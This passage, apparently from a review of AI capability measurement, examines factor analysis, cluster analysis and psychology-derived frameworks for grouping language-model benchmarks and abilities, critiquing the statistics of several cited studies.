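Hardy and colleagues ranked the models again by their general factor, after adjusting for size, deployment type and contributor. The overall order was similar (a rank correlation of 0.86), and about 90% of the models in the top tenth stayed there. But only one of the about 43 models in the top 1% kept its place in that group.

Some reshuffling at the top is inevitable, because small differences separate the models there. But if both sets of scores followed a bell curve with this correlation, about half of the top 1% would have remained. Either the leading models owed an unusually large part of their advantage to something other than the general factor, or the adjustment affected them unusually strongly. Some may have been tuned for the leaderboard. The adjustment can also pull a model's estimate towards what its size, tuning and contributor would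 predict, which penalizes a small model that is exceptionally good. The study has no outside measure, such as performance in real work, to show which ranking is more accurate. Users choosing among the top few models have reason to distrust small leads, but they have no strong reason to prefer the adjusted order.

### Copies of the same model

Many models on the leaderboard are modified versions of a base model such as Llama. Contributors fine-tune the base model (train it further), merge it with another model, or store its parameters at lower precision. The modified versions share most of the base model's strengths and weaknesses, so they are not independent observations, and treating them as independent is called pseudo-replication.

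Correlation between related models can greatly reduce the effective sample size. Hardy and colleagues sorted their 4,281 models into 119 architecture groups, an average of 36 models each. If scores within a group have a correlation of 0.5, the formula used earlier for items that share a source gives a variance 1 + 35 × 0.5 = 18.5 times as large as for independent models. The 4,281 models then carry about as much information as 231 independent ones.

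Pseudo-replication can also change the factors. If hundreds of fine-tuned copies of one base model are good at mathematics and bad at following instructions, their shared profile is counted hundreds of times in the correlations. Hardy and colleagues allow for shared contributors when they estimate the effects of size and tuning, but not when they compare the six structures. The tests in which the bifactor model was significantly better in every draw of questions therefore overstate the certainty of that result.

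Another approach is to remove near-copies before the analysis. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, started with 3,862 models from an earlier version of the leaderboard. They used a clustering program to remove near-duplicates, which left 2,680, then dropped models that had disappeared from the site and one duplicate name, which left 2,415. Finally, they treated two models of the same size as too similar if a few letter changes would turn one name into the other, and this reduced the set to 591.

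The results were very similar with 591 models, 1,599 (chosen by judgment) and 2,415, which is reassuring. But names don't reliably show which models share a base model, because two contributors can fine-tune the same one and give their versions completely different names. The 591 therefore probably still include many related models.

### Is the general factor just model size?

Differences in model size, like differences between generations, could produce a general factor even if models had no common ability.

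Ilić and Gignac tested a structure taken from human psychology. They assigned 12 tests to four human abilities: fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems), quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, and domain-specific knowledge. According to Kearns, this division did not fit acceptably. Ilić and Gignac settled on a general factor that affects all the tests, plus one combined factor for knowledge and reading. The fit of that structure was good by CFI (0.984) but mediocre by RMSEA (0.089). Because they chose it after the planned structure failed, it needs testing on new models.

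The general factor explained 65.6% of the variance in scores. Model size explained about 25% of the variance in the general factor, and its effect diminished as models grew. Using a different method, Hardy and colleagues attribute 26% of the variation in scores to the average effect of size, after removing differences in benchmark difficulty.

Kearns argues that the general factor is largely a proxy for size. His structured capabilities model makes size a cause of the capabilities, instead of leaving the factors to absorb it:

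capabilities = w × log(size) + residual

scores = L × capabilities + error

The weights w give the effect of size on each capability, and L holds the loadings. Kearns fitted this structure, with five factors, to the scores of 4,395 leaderboard models on 19 BBH subtasks. Although the structure specifies a role for size, the analysis is exploratory because the loadings were free. He also adjusted the scores for guessing and converted them to log odds, so that capabilities affect scores along a logistic curve.

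An ordinary factor analysis of the raw scores found one dominant factor with 72% of the variance that the factors explained. In the structured model, the largest factor had only 41%. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was an illusion created by size. But he also fitted a version that used the log odds and left out size:

| Model of the log odds | CFI | RMSEA | AIC | Three largest factors |
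|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without size | 0.984 | 0.062 | 222,038 | 41%, 37%, 14% |
| With size | 0.978 | 0.068 | 218,743 | 41%, 36%, 14% |

The dominant factor splits in almost the same way whether or not model size is included, so the conversion to log odds must account for most of the change.

The fit measures are also mixed. CFI and RMSEA are slightly better for the version without size. The Akaike information criterion (AIC), which weighs likelihood against the number of parameters, is lower, and therefore better, for the version with size. The AIC result is good evidence that size helps to predict scores, but it does not show that nothing general remains once size is known.

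A simpler analysis in the same thesis addresses that question directly. Kearns fitted a logistic curve of score against size for each subtask and correlated the residuals. The average correlation between subtasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. If size were the only thing the subtasks had in common, the correlation would have fallen to about zero. Size explained between 12% and 52% of the variance in each subtask. Two subtasks that each correlate at 0.6 with size would correlate with each other at only 0.36 (0.6 × 0.6) if nothing else linked them.

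Size therefore explains part of the general factor, but probably less than half. The rest may reflect scale in a broader sense, because the parameter count leaves out the amount and quality of training data. A recent small model can outperform an older one many times its size. If size makes models better at almost everything, it is a cause of general ability, so finding its effect does not show that the ability isn't real. In practice, though, a general factor estimated from models of very different sizes may give little information about models of the same size.

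### Predicting a subtask that was left out

Kearns also tested whether his capability estimates carry over to new tasks. He left out one subtask at a time and estimated capabilities from the other 18. He then used the 80% of models that scored lowest on the missing subtask to fit the relationship between those capabilities and its scores, and predicted the scores of the top 20%. He compared these predictions with ones based on principal components, as in the observational scaling laws of Ruan and colleagues, and ones based on model size alone.

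| Method | Average squared error | Subtasks with a lower error than size alone |
|---|---|---|
| Structured capabilities | 1.16 | 19 of 19 |
| Principal components | 1.47 | 19 of 19 |
| Size alone | 3.56 | – |

The structured model beat principal components on 12 of the 19 subtasks, but the difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.64). That test treats the two sets of errors as unrelated, although both methods predicted the same subtasks. A paired test on the published errors gives p of about 0.18, which is still weak evidence. One subtask, on the order of events in time, accounts for 70% of the difference between the averages.

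Both methods are far more accurate than size alone. A model's performance on other tasks contains much information that its parameter count does not, which is strong evidence against the idea that the shared factor is merely a stand-in for size. However, all 19 subtasks are multiple-choice questions from one benchmark, so the test does not show that these capabilities would predict performance on other kinds of work, such as writing software.

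### Whether a factor means the same thing in different groups

Comparing two groups on a factor requires measurement invariance, which means that test-takers with the same ability have the same expected score on each test, regardless of group. In a factor model, the expected score is an intercept plus the loading times the ability. Suppose two model families both gain 10 points on a coding benchmark for each unit of ability, but at an ability of zero the first scores 50% and the second scores 58% because its developer trained it on similar problems. A model from the second family then scores 8 points higher than an equally able model from the first. If the loadings also differ, the same rise in score corresponds to a different rise in ability in each family.

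Researchers normally test invariance in steps, checking first whether the same pattern of loadings fits each group, then whether the loadings are equal across groups, and then whether the intercepts are also equal. Comparing average ability between groups requires all three. A good fit in a pooled sample of many model families doesn't establish any of them.

The same problem arises when researchers name a factor found in machines after a human ability. Ilić and Gignac class HellaSwag, which involves choosing which of four sentences most plausibly continues a short scene, as a test of fluid reasoning. This may be an unfamiliar problem for a person, but a language model is trained throughout on continuing text. A high score could therefore reflect reasoning in a person but practice in a model. Ilić and Gignac recognize this difficulty, and they call their general factor "artificial general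 ability" to leave open whether it represents intelligence or achievement, meaning acquired expertise.

Factor names can be misleading even without the comparison to humans. Hardy and colleagues cite an analysis by Polo and colleagues in which a factor named "general knowledge" mattered eight times as much for WinoGrande's language puzzles as for MMLU-Pro, which tests general knowledge.

Kearns adds that factor analysis normally assumes a sample from a reasonably stable population, which language models may not form. Developers tend to release only the models that did well in internal tests, and the mix of models changes quickly. Kearns, like Hardy and colleagues, uses a leaderboard of open models. It stopped taking submissions in March 2025 because its benchmarks did not cover newer reasoning and agent abilities. Hardy and colleagues caution that these models do not represent all language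 models.

It is therefore risky to apply the results to frontier systems, the most capable models of the leading companies. There are far fewer of these systems and they differ less in ability, so the general factor could account for a much smaller share of the variance. Their developers rarely publish parameter counts, so outsiders usually cannot adjust for size. It would also be almost impossible to separate the contributor's share of the variance from the architecture's, because each company generally builds its own architecture. Analysts can separate the two on the open leaderboard because many contributors there use the same architecture.

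## Grouping tasks and models by cluster analysis

Factor analysis gives each benchmark a loading on every factor, so a set of programming problems that require advanced mathematics can load on both a coding factor and a mathematics factor. Cluster analysis instead puts that benchmark into a single group with the benchmarks it most resembles. A developer can then report one average per group, but the grouping does not show that the benchmark belongs partly to two domains.

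Researchers can cluster benchmarks, individual benchmark items, or models. In each case they choose a distance, which measures how different two objects of that kind are, and an algorithm that forms groups from the distances.

### Choosing a distance

The simplest distance between two benchmarks is one minus their correlation. Zan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can the capability of Large Language Models be described by human ability?*, use √(2(1 − r)), where r is the correlation between the models' ranks on the two benchmarks. Using ranks keeps a few extreme scores from dominating the result. Kim, Gil and colleagues (2026), in *EuraGovExam*, study scanned civil-service exams and compare each subject's correlations with all the subjects. Two subjects are close if their lists of correlations are similar.

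For models, the choice of distance can reverse the result. Suppose that three models have these scores:

| Model | Coding | Mathematics | Vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| Y | 50% | 40% | 30% |
| Z | 70% | 80% | 90% |

X and Y have a correlation of 1, because both are best at coding and worst at vision by the same margins. But in straight-line distance, X is 69 points from Y and only 28 from Z. Correlation therefore groups models by their strengths and weaknesses, while straight-line distance groups them largely by overall ability.

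### Average linkage and Ward's method

Hierarchical clustering starts with every benchmark in its own cluster and repeatedly joins the two closest clusters. Average linkage defines the distance between two clusters as the average over all pairs with one benchmark in each. Take four benchmarks with these correlations:

| | Code | Knowledge | Vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
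| Code | | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Knowledge | | | 0.5 |

If distance is defined as one minus the correlation, mathematics and code join first, at 0.1. Knowledge is 0.3 from mathematics and 0.4 from code, so it joins them at the average, 0.35. Vision joins last, at its average distance from the other three, (0.5 + 0.6 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.53. The researcher chooses where to cut this sequence. A cut at 0.45 leaves two clusters, with vision on its own, and a cut at 0.2 leaves three.

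Ward's method joins the two clusters whose merger adds least to the spread within clusters. For clusters with n₁ and n₂ members and a distance d between their centers, the added spread is

n₁n₂ / (n₁ + n₂) × d²

The squared distance between two single benchmarks is 2(1 − r), so joining mathematics and code adds 0.10 to the within-cluster sum of squares. Joining knowledge to that pair would add 0.43, while joining it to vision would add 0.50. Ward's method therefore gives the same order as average linkage, but only narrowly. If the correlation between knowledge and vision were 0.6 instead of 0.5, joining them would add 0.40 and Ward's method would pair them, while average linkage would still put knowledge with mathematics and code. With 52 models, a correlation of 0.5 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.26 to 0.68, so chance could easily cause a change of that size.

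### K-means and the silhouette score

K-means requires the researcher to choose the number of clusters, k, in advance. The algorithm places k centers, assigns every point to the nearest one, moves each center to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. Different starting positions can lead to different clusters.

The silhouette score measures how well a point fits its cluster:

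s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is the point's average distance to the other members of its own cluster, and b is its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. The score is near 1 for a point deep inside a well-separated cluster, about 0 for one on the border between two clusters, and negative for one closer to another cluster. A point alone in its cluster gets 0 by convention.

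If we divide the four benchmarks into two clusters, the knowledge benchmark has a = 0.35 and b = 0.5, so its silhouette is 0.30. The average silhouette over all four benchmarks is 0.37 with two clusters and 0.35 with three, which gives almost no reason to prefer one clustering over the other.

### Groups where none exist

These algorithms return groups even when the data contain none. Suppose ten models score 10%, 20%, and so on up to 100%. The scores are evenly spaced, so there is no natural place to divide them, but k-means with two clusters still separates the bottom five from the top five. The average silhouette is 0.56, well above the 0.37 for the four benchmarks. Choosing the number of clusters with the highest silhouette does not solve this problem, because the silhouette is undefined for a single cluster and the method therefore always splits the data into at least two.

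A permutation test repeatedly shuffles each model's results among the items, reruns the entire clustering, and compares the resulting silhouettes with the one from the real data. Shuffling also destroys the general factor, so if items merely range from easy to hard, the real data will still look more structured than the shuffled data, even though the items form no groups. A stricter test replaces the shuffled data with scores simulated from a single-factor or item response model.

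Bootstrapping the models tests whether the benchmark clusters depend on which models were sampled. The researcher clusters the benchmarks in each resample and counts how often each pair lands in the same cluster.

Researchers can also check whether different algorithms agree. The adjusted Rand index measures the agreement between two groupings:

index = (T − E) / (M − E)

T is the number of pairs that both groupings place in the same cluster, E is the number expected by chance, and M is the average number of pairs joined per grouping. The index is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for unrelated ones. In the example with a knowledge–vision correlation of 0.6, average linkage with two clusters joins three of the six possible pairs and Ward's method joins two. They share one pair, mathematics and code. The number expected by chance is also 3 × 2 / 6 = 1, so the index is 0, even though both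 algorithms used the same correlations.

### Clusters for training decisions

The Allen Institute for AI used cluster analysis while developing Olmo 3, a family of open language models. Its researchers choose training data by comparing small trial models, but on a single benchmark these models often score close to chance or differ by less than the noise. Averaging over similar benchmarks gives steadier scores. To find benchmarks that rank models similarly, *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) applies Ward's method to about 23,000 scores from 70 models made by other developers.

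They set the cut-off by hand, then moved some tasks so that each cluster had a single format. For example, they put all tasks that require running code into one cluster. They also split the multiple-choice tasks into scientific and technical subjects and all others. This left six clusters: the two multiple-choice groups, questions with written answers, mathematics, code, and filling gaps in code. These clusters suit their purpose because they match the kinds of training data that the developers can change. However, the clusters are not independent evidence of six abilities, because they depend on these manual choices.

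Models with similar cluster averages can also differ widely on individual benchmarks. Among the comparison models, Nemotron Nano 9B averages 49.8% on the mathematics cluster and Gemma 2 9B averages 48.8%, but on MATH, one of the cluster's three benchmarks, Nemotron scores 4.5% and Gemma 32.9%. Nemotron's low MATH score may reflect a problem with answer format, since it scores 82.3% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

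### Comparing clusters with human categories

Zan and colleagues tested whether benchmarks that supposedly measure the same human ability cluster together. They sorted 37 benchmarks into categories such as understanding, examinations and coding, then clustered them by average linkage, using results from 52 models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. They left out larger models so that size would not determine the rankings.

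All six examination benchmarks fell into one cluster, and the two coding benchmarks had a rank correlation of 0.78, but the three summarization benchmarks fell into three different clusters. Among the common-sense benchmarks, SIQA, whose questions are about social situations, had correlations of only 0.20 and 0.06 with the other two. This could mean that SIQA tests a separate ability, but noisy scores would also lower its correlations, and clustering cannot distinguish between these explanations.

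The introduction lists applying knowledge among the stable abilities, but the detailed analysis concludes that it is not stable because knowledge benchmarks split between two clusters.

Zan and colleagues also clustered results from 30 models with 10 to 20 billion parameters. The largest cluster grew from 24 benchmarks to 34, which they take as a sign that performance converges as models grow. But they report 37 benchmarks in most of the paper and 52 for the larger models. If both figures are right, the largest cluster contained 65% of the benchmarks in both analyses, and there was no convergence.

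The study reports that four linkage methods, including Ward's, gave no fundamentally different results, which makes it less likely that the clusters are a product of one algorithm. However, all four methods used the same models, and the study reports no permutation or resampling test.

### Grouping items by which models fail them

*FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) clusters individual items because a benchmark can contain many kinds of question. The data cover 18 models and 2,664 items from six benchmarks. Saban kept the 1,253 items that at least one of four recent OpenAI and Anthropic models failed. Each item's position depends mainly on which of the 18 models passed it and slightly on the meaning of its text. A density-based algorithm, which forms clusters where points are close together and can leave isolated points out, found 25 clusters with an average silhouette of 0.119.

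Saban reports that 86.7% of the clusters contain items from at least two benchmarks, which would make benchmark names a poor guide to what is hard for models. That percentage is impossible for 25 clusters, because 21 of 25 is 84% and 22 of 25 is 88%. It matches 13 of 15, and an earlier version of the analysis had 15 clusters.

The number of clusters also depends heavily on how missing data are handled. More than half of the pass-or-fail results were missing, and Saban filled each gap with the model's average. Filling the gaps with zeros instead gives 10 clusters and a silhouette of 0.774. The higher silhouette may be an artifact, because items that the same models never attempted share the same zeros.

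Some of the recorded failures are doubtful. All four of the recent models failed 453 of the 500 items from MBPP, a test of short Python programs, and 356 of the 500 from MMLU. Yet Ettinger and colleagues report a score of 86.4% on MMLU for their own 32-billion-parameter model. The most likely explanation is a fault in the prompts or the marking, which could also explain why MMLU's knowledge questions clustered with MBPP's programming tasks, since the same models would appear to fail both.

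The stability checks are inconclusive. In 1,000 permutations, no shuffled table had a silhouette as high as the real one, but Saban kept the original cluster labels instead of reclustering each shuffled table. Labels fitted to the real data will fit shuffled data badly. Resampling the items gave an adjusted Rand index of 0.99, but the 18 models and the items' positions stayed fixed, so this does not show that different models would produce the same clusters.

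Leaving out one model at a time gives more useful evidence. Saban formed clusters from the other 17 models, gave the missing model 50 items spread across those clusters, and ranked the clusters by how often it failed. Kendall's τ between this ranking and the ranking from all items was 0.81, where 1 means identical rankings. It was 0.64 for items spread across benchmarks and 0.34 for random items. With 100 items, the benchmark-based sample did slightly better than the cluster-based one (0.76 against 0.74). Clusters may therefore help when an evaluator can use very few items, though testing samples by how well they rank clusters favors those designed to cover every cluster.

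### Grouping items by content

Grouping items by their content requires no results from other models. *EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to describe the capability each item requires, then represents the descriptions as points, with similar descriptions close together. It divides the items by k-means, using the number of clusters with the highest silhouette, and repeats this within each cluster until it reaches single items. The language model then summarizes each branch of the resulting tree. Because the search for the number of clusters starts at two, the method always divides a group.

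On MATH, GPT-4o mini solved 75.1% of the items about counting combinations and arrangements, but only 49.1% of those that apply trigonometry to geometry. To find such weaknesses, Zeng and colleagues test whether the model's accuracy in each branch is significantly below a chosen threshold. They do not correct for the number of tests, so if the true accuracy were exactly at the threshold in 100 branches, testing each at the 5% level would wrongly flag up to about five of them.

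The groups were still useful. Models generally scored below the threshold on new items from their weak branches, and training data aimed at the weaknesses raised one model's accuracy on MATH 2.5 times as much as data aimed at mathematics in general. This is good evidence that the groups can guide training, but items with similar descriptions do not necessarily depend on the same underlying ability.

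A model can also appear weak on a branch because of how answers are scored. Zeng and colleagues applied their method to Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, and found a branch in which much weaker models ranked above GPT-4. Many of the requests in that branch were toxic, and voters tended to prefer models that complied over models that refused.

Subject labels can also mislead because scores may depend on the region a question comes from. In the civil-service exams, Kim and colleagues found that the variance in scores between regions was about 2.5 times the variance between subjects. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, scored 96% on Taiwanese questions and 31% on Japanese ones. The regions' exams contain different mixes of subjects, so two subjects may look similar partly because their questions come from the same country.

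### What clusters can add to domain forecasts

Anyone forecasting AI capability in coding or mathematics must first decide which benchmarks belong to that domain. Clusters can inform this decision, and averaging within a cluster reduces noise. Clusters can also indicate that a domain is too broad. For instance, the results of Zan and colleagues are a reason not to forecast a single date for common-sense reasoning.

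Benchmarks in the same cluster can reach a threshold years apart, because correlations don't measure difficulty. GSM8K and MATH are both in Olmo 3's mathematics cluster, but the 7-billion-parameter base model scores 75.5% on the first and 40.0% on the second, so the date when their average crosses a threshold would not be accurate for either benchmark. Cluster membership may also change as models improve. The knowledge benchmarks that were in separate clusters among small models were in the same cluster among models with 10–20 billion parameters, although 30 models are too few to establish such a change.

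None of these five studies uses its clusters to forecast when models will reach a threshold. *FailureScope* comes closest by predicting the failures of held-out models, but Saban held out only models of similar strength and makes no claim about much stronger ones. A forecaster could test whether clusters help by forming them from models released before a certain date, extrapolating each cluster's average, and checking whether this predicts later models better than single benchmarks or a general index do.

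## Domains taken from psychology: scoring abilities against a theory

Factor analysis and clustering can detect only abilities in which the tested models differ. If no model can remember yesterday's conversation, every model scores zero on a test of that ability, and no factor can reflect it. Researchers avoid this by listing the abilities first and then testing for each one. They usually take the list from psychology, so they have to ask whether categories developed for people suit machines.

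### Ten domains from a model of human abilities

The most common starting point is the Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) model, which psychologists built from about a century of factor analyses of human test scores. It has three levels, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing in the middle, and narrow abilities such as spatial scanning at the bottom. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), a standard version lists 16 broad abilities and more than 80 narrow ones.

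Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, use this model to define artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they describe as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They leave out physical abilities such as touch and movement, and arrange the rest into ten domains worth 10 points each:

| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
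| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory: storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory: retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 scores full marks in mathematics and none in memory storage, which covers tasks such as recalling an address the user mentioned earlier in the day. Its results also vary within domains. All 6 of its points for auditory processing come from recognizing speech and speaking, and it gets none for rhythm, musical judgment or telling speech sounds apart.

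These scores are human judgments and come without margins of error. The framework describes tasks instead of fixing a list of items, and Hendrycks and colleagues accept that different graders may reach different totals. The scoring is also coarse. Both models get 0 of the 4 points for avoiding hallucinations (invented facts), though one may invent facts more often than the other.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the framework with fixing its domains in advance, so that a system cannot pass by excelling at a favorable subset. It also distinguishes the CHC model, which predates the debate about AGI, from later decisions about how to adapt the tests and weight the results. Evidence that the CHC model describes people well therefore does not support any particular set of weights. The framework has no domain for coding, so measuring that skill requires other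 data.

### How the weights and the average change the total

Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth but acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable. Even with equal weights, how much an ability counts depends on how the domains are divided. The CHC list treats long-term storage and retrieval as one ability, but they split it in two, which gives long-term memory 20 points instead of 10. If we merge the two and weight the resulting nine domains equally, GPT-5's total rises from 57% to 61%.

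Other researchers have used the same model very differently. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) gives half the weight to a single sensory and motor domain, so a program with perfect reasoning and no body would score 50%.

A more basic question is whether strength in one domain should make up for weakness in another. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that it should not, because reasoning depends on memory and an absent ability can hold back the whole system. He replaces the ordinary average with the generalized mean of the n domain scores s:

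Mₚ = ((1/n) Σ sᵢᵖ)^(1/p)

With p = 1 this is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores count for more. The formula approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and the minimum as p approaches minus infinity. Fourati's preferred measure averages Mₚ over all values of p from −1 to 1. The table compares his results with totals under other rules:

| Rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 27% | 57% |
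| Half the weight on knowledge, language and mathematics | 36% | 68% |
| Half the weight on the three memory domains | 25% | 48% |
| Geometric mean (Fourati) | 0% | 16% |
| Average over p from −1 to 1 (Fourati) | 7% | 24% |
| Minimum | 0% | 0% |

Fourati starts from an ordinary average of 58% for GPT-5, one point above the total in the first table, but this difference has little effect on his results. The value he substitutes for zero scores has a much larger effect. He needs a substitute because a geometric mean is zero if any score is zero. His geometric mean of 16% corresponds to a substitute of 0.0001%. With 1% instead, the geometric mean would be 39%, and his preferred measure would rise from 24% to about 36%. No test of memory could distinguish 0.0001% from 1%, so neither measure is a reliable guide to how general GPT-5 is.

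Fourati also points out that two versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, and that these scores are closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak support because a model's score on a benchmark depends on how hard the designers made it, so there is no reason for the ARC-AGI-2 scores to agree with either figure.

The minimum hides progress that the average shows. It is zero for both models, although GPT-5 improved in seven of the ten domains. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90% in total and still be crippled by having no memory storage, and they recommend publishing the whole profile of domain scores. *From Checklists to Clusters* (Reynolds, 2025) raises the same objection to equal weights.

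The profile also matters for forecasts. A straight line through the two models' total scores, plotted by release date, reaches 100% around the start of 2029. But 23 of GPT-5's 43 missing points are in memory storage, memory retrieval and speed, where it scored no better than GPT-4, so reaching 100% by then would require rapid progress in those domains.

### Rating what each task demands

Hendrycks and colleagues rate models against a list of abilities. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) rates both models and tasks, using a method called ADeLe (annotated demand levels). Of its 18 scales, 11 cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual a task is and how much work it involves, both of which can make a task harder without requiring more ability.

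Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more. In a well-known psychological test, Sally puts a marble in a basket, Anne moves it while Sally is away, and the test-taker must say where Sally will look for it. This question might demand level 4 in understanding other minds and level 0 in quantitative reasoning.

Zhou and colleagues used a language model to rate 16,108 items from 63 tasks on the scales, and they report that its ratings agreed with those of human raters. They tested 15 language models and plotted each model's success rate against the level demanded on each scale. For example, a model might solve 94% of items at level 1 of logical reasoning, 80% at level 2, 50% at level 3 and 20% at level 4. These rates lie on a logistic curve, and we can summarize the model's ability as 3, the level at which it succeeds half the time.

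The curve resembles the one in an item response model, but item difficulty comes from a written scale instead of other models' answers. Adding new models to the sample therefore doesn't change a model's ability estimate, and an evaluator can estimate the difficulty of an item that no model has attempted.

One can predict whether a language model will succeed on a new task by comparing the task's demands with the model's abilities. If a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales and a task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model will probably fail because its ability on the second scale is too low. For more accurate predictions, Zhou and colleagues train a separate statistical model on each language model's results, with the tasks' demand levels as inputs.

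After *Nature* published the study in 2026, the ADeLe Team reported the accuracy of these predictions as an AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Across the 15 models, the AUC averaged 0.82 for new items from familiar tasks and 0.80 for items from tasks left out of training. On the left-out tasks, it ranged from 0.73 for the smallest Llama model to 0.85 for GPT-4o.

Zhou and colleagues compared ADeLe with predictors based on embeddings (numerical representations of text) or on fine-tuning. They report that ADeLe predicted success on individual items better, especially on items from new tasks and new benchmarks.

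An AUC of 0.80 doesn't show that all 18 scales are needed, because a rough rating of overall difficulty could provide much of that predictive power. The ADeLe Team notes that the scale for amount of work, which reflects how long a task would take a person, was very predictive.

The separate scales are more useful for explaining results. Zhou and colleagues found that knowledge depended mostly on a model's size, while models trained to reason at length did better at logic, mathematics and understanding other minds. They also compared the abilities that 14 benchmarks require with those their designers say they measure. The overlap was 40% at best, 17% for MMLU-Pro and zero for nine of the benchmarks. The comparison is strict, because a benchmark counts as measuring an ability only if it has enough items at every level of that ability. A set of uniformly hard reasoning problems would fail, even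 though solving them requires reasoning.

### Three tests from neuropsychology

Haznitrama and colleagues, whose factor analysis of 156 models found a single factor, also adapted three established tests of human cognition. Raven's matrices show a grid of patterns with one missing. In the spatial working memory test, the test-taker opens boxes to find hidden tokens and should avoid boxes that cannot contain one. In the Wisconsin card-sorting test, the test-taker matches cards by a hidden rule that changes without warning.

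In the box test, the score is the share of tokens found, multiplied by one minus the ratio of errors to valid guesses. A model that finds 6 of 8 tokens with 5 errors in 50 guesses scores 0.75 × 0.90 ≈ 0.68.

The ten models did worse when the material came as images instead of text, but people did not. In the box test, GPT-5 scored 0.63 with images alone and 0.99 when text accompanied them, although the text added no information. Results also varied between runs. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41 on the easy image version, with a standard deviation of 0.38 over three identical runs.

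Adapting a test can change what it measures. People mostly lose points in the box test because they forget which boxes they have opened. Eleven participants averaged 0.90 from memory and 0.98 when they could see their earlier moves. The language models always saw their earlier moves, so the test no longer measured their ability to hold information in mind. Haznitrama and colleagues argue that it still measures the ability to use that information. That is reasonable, but the models' scores are not comparable with human scores on the original test.

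Average scores on the three tests closely followed average scores on ordinary benchmarks, as reported earlier. To check whether each test measures its intended ability, Haznitrama and colleagues compared its scores with those on a benchmark that should require the same ability. The image version of Raven's matrices had a correlation of 0.87 with ARC-AGI-2, but only six models had scores on both, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.20 to 0.99. The other two tests had correlations of 0.43 and 0.24 with their benchmarks, and neither was statistically significant with ten models. These results are weak evidence that the tests isolate three separate abilities.

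### The case for a theory of capability

A list of abilities does not specify how they combine to produce an answer. Jo and Wilson argue that evaluators should state this too, and they describe several theories from educational testing. In one of them, the cognitive diagnostic model, each item requires certain skills:

P(correct) = 1 − s if the model has the required skills, and g otherwise

Here s is the chance of a slip and g is the chance of a lucky guess. The problem 3 + 4 − 1 requires addition and subtraction. If s is 10% and g is 20%, a model that can only add has a 20% chance of solving it. Some problems have alternative solutions, so a model with any one of the listed skills has a 90% chance. Requiring every skill resembles taking the minimum of the domain scores, because lacking a single skill reduces the chance of success to g.

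Jo and Wilson applied four theories to seven open models on eight language and reasoning tasks, with the questions phrased in several ways. One model had the same accuracy on two tasks, but the item response model gave it a lower ability on the task with easier questions. In the cognitive diagnostic model, weak social reasoning was the only possible explanation for poor movie recommendations. Another theory included world knowledge as an additional skill, which explained part of the failure, and its estimates of the models' social reasoning were much higher.

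The experiment shows that the choice of theory can change the conclusion, but not which theory is right. Jo and Wilson propose that evaluators publish a card stating what a higher score means, what skills the tasks require, which sources of variation they allowed for, and whether other theories give the same result.

Jo and Wilson also respond to researchers who treat benchmarks as quick engineering tools, for which a simple average is good enough, and to those who care only whether a score predicts results in real use. They accept both purposes but argue that hidden assumptions cause problems when people reuse the scores to make claims about general progress. This argument is convincing when the claim is that models have become better at reasoning, but less convincing when a developer is choosing between two versions of a model for one product, because the developer can test both on that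 product's tasks.

### Do human categories fit machines?

The main objection to borrowing human categories is that they describe how people differ. The ADeLe Team explains that factor analysis misses any ability that nearly everyone in a population has or lacks. The team makes this point about AI models, whose population changes every year, and regards the human population as stable, but the same reasoning counts against applying human factors to machines. Almost every healthy adult can remember yesterday's events, so human test scores are little help in describing a system that does calculus perfectly but remembers nothing. The same score may also reflect different abilities in people and machines, which is a problem of measurement invariance.

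Haznitrama and colleagues found some evidence of such a mismatch. The test versions that people found harder were generally also harder for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. For the other eight models, the relation was absent or reversed.

Researchers who use human categories also disagree about which ones to keep. Zhou and colleagues consider working memory and processing speed uninformative for AI, and Jo and Wilson note that a model's response time often depends on hardware and network delays. But Hendrycks and colleagues give the two domains together a fifth of the total score. Without those domains, GPT-5's total would be 62.5% instead of 57%.

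Hendrycks and colleagues defend their starting point by arguing that humans are the only existing example of general intelligence. They want to know whether an AI system can do what an educated adult can, and how AI models differ from one another does not matter for that purpose. This is a good defense of their definition, but it does not show that the ten domains are separate abilities in a machine, or that a domain score predicts performance on other tasks. They acknowledge that their measure does not directly predict automation.

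The ADeLe Team defines abilities before testing any models and then checks whether they predict results on new tasks. The team reports that the initial choice of categories matters little, as long as researchers build predictive models and select the scales that help. This makes the method less dependent on human psychology, but it also means that accurate predictions cannot show that these 18 abilities are the right ones, since another list might predict equally well. Forecasters may only need a scale on which old and new models remain comparable, even if the list isn't the right one. The 15 published profiles stop at o1, so they don't cover progress since 2024.

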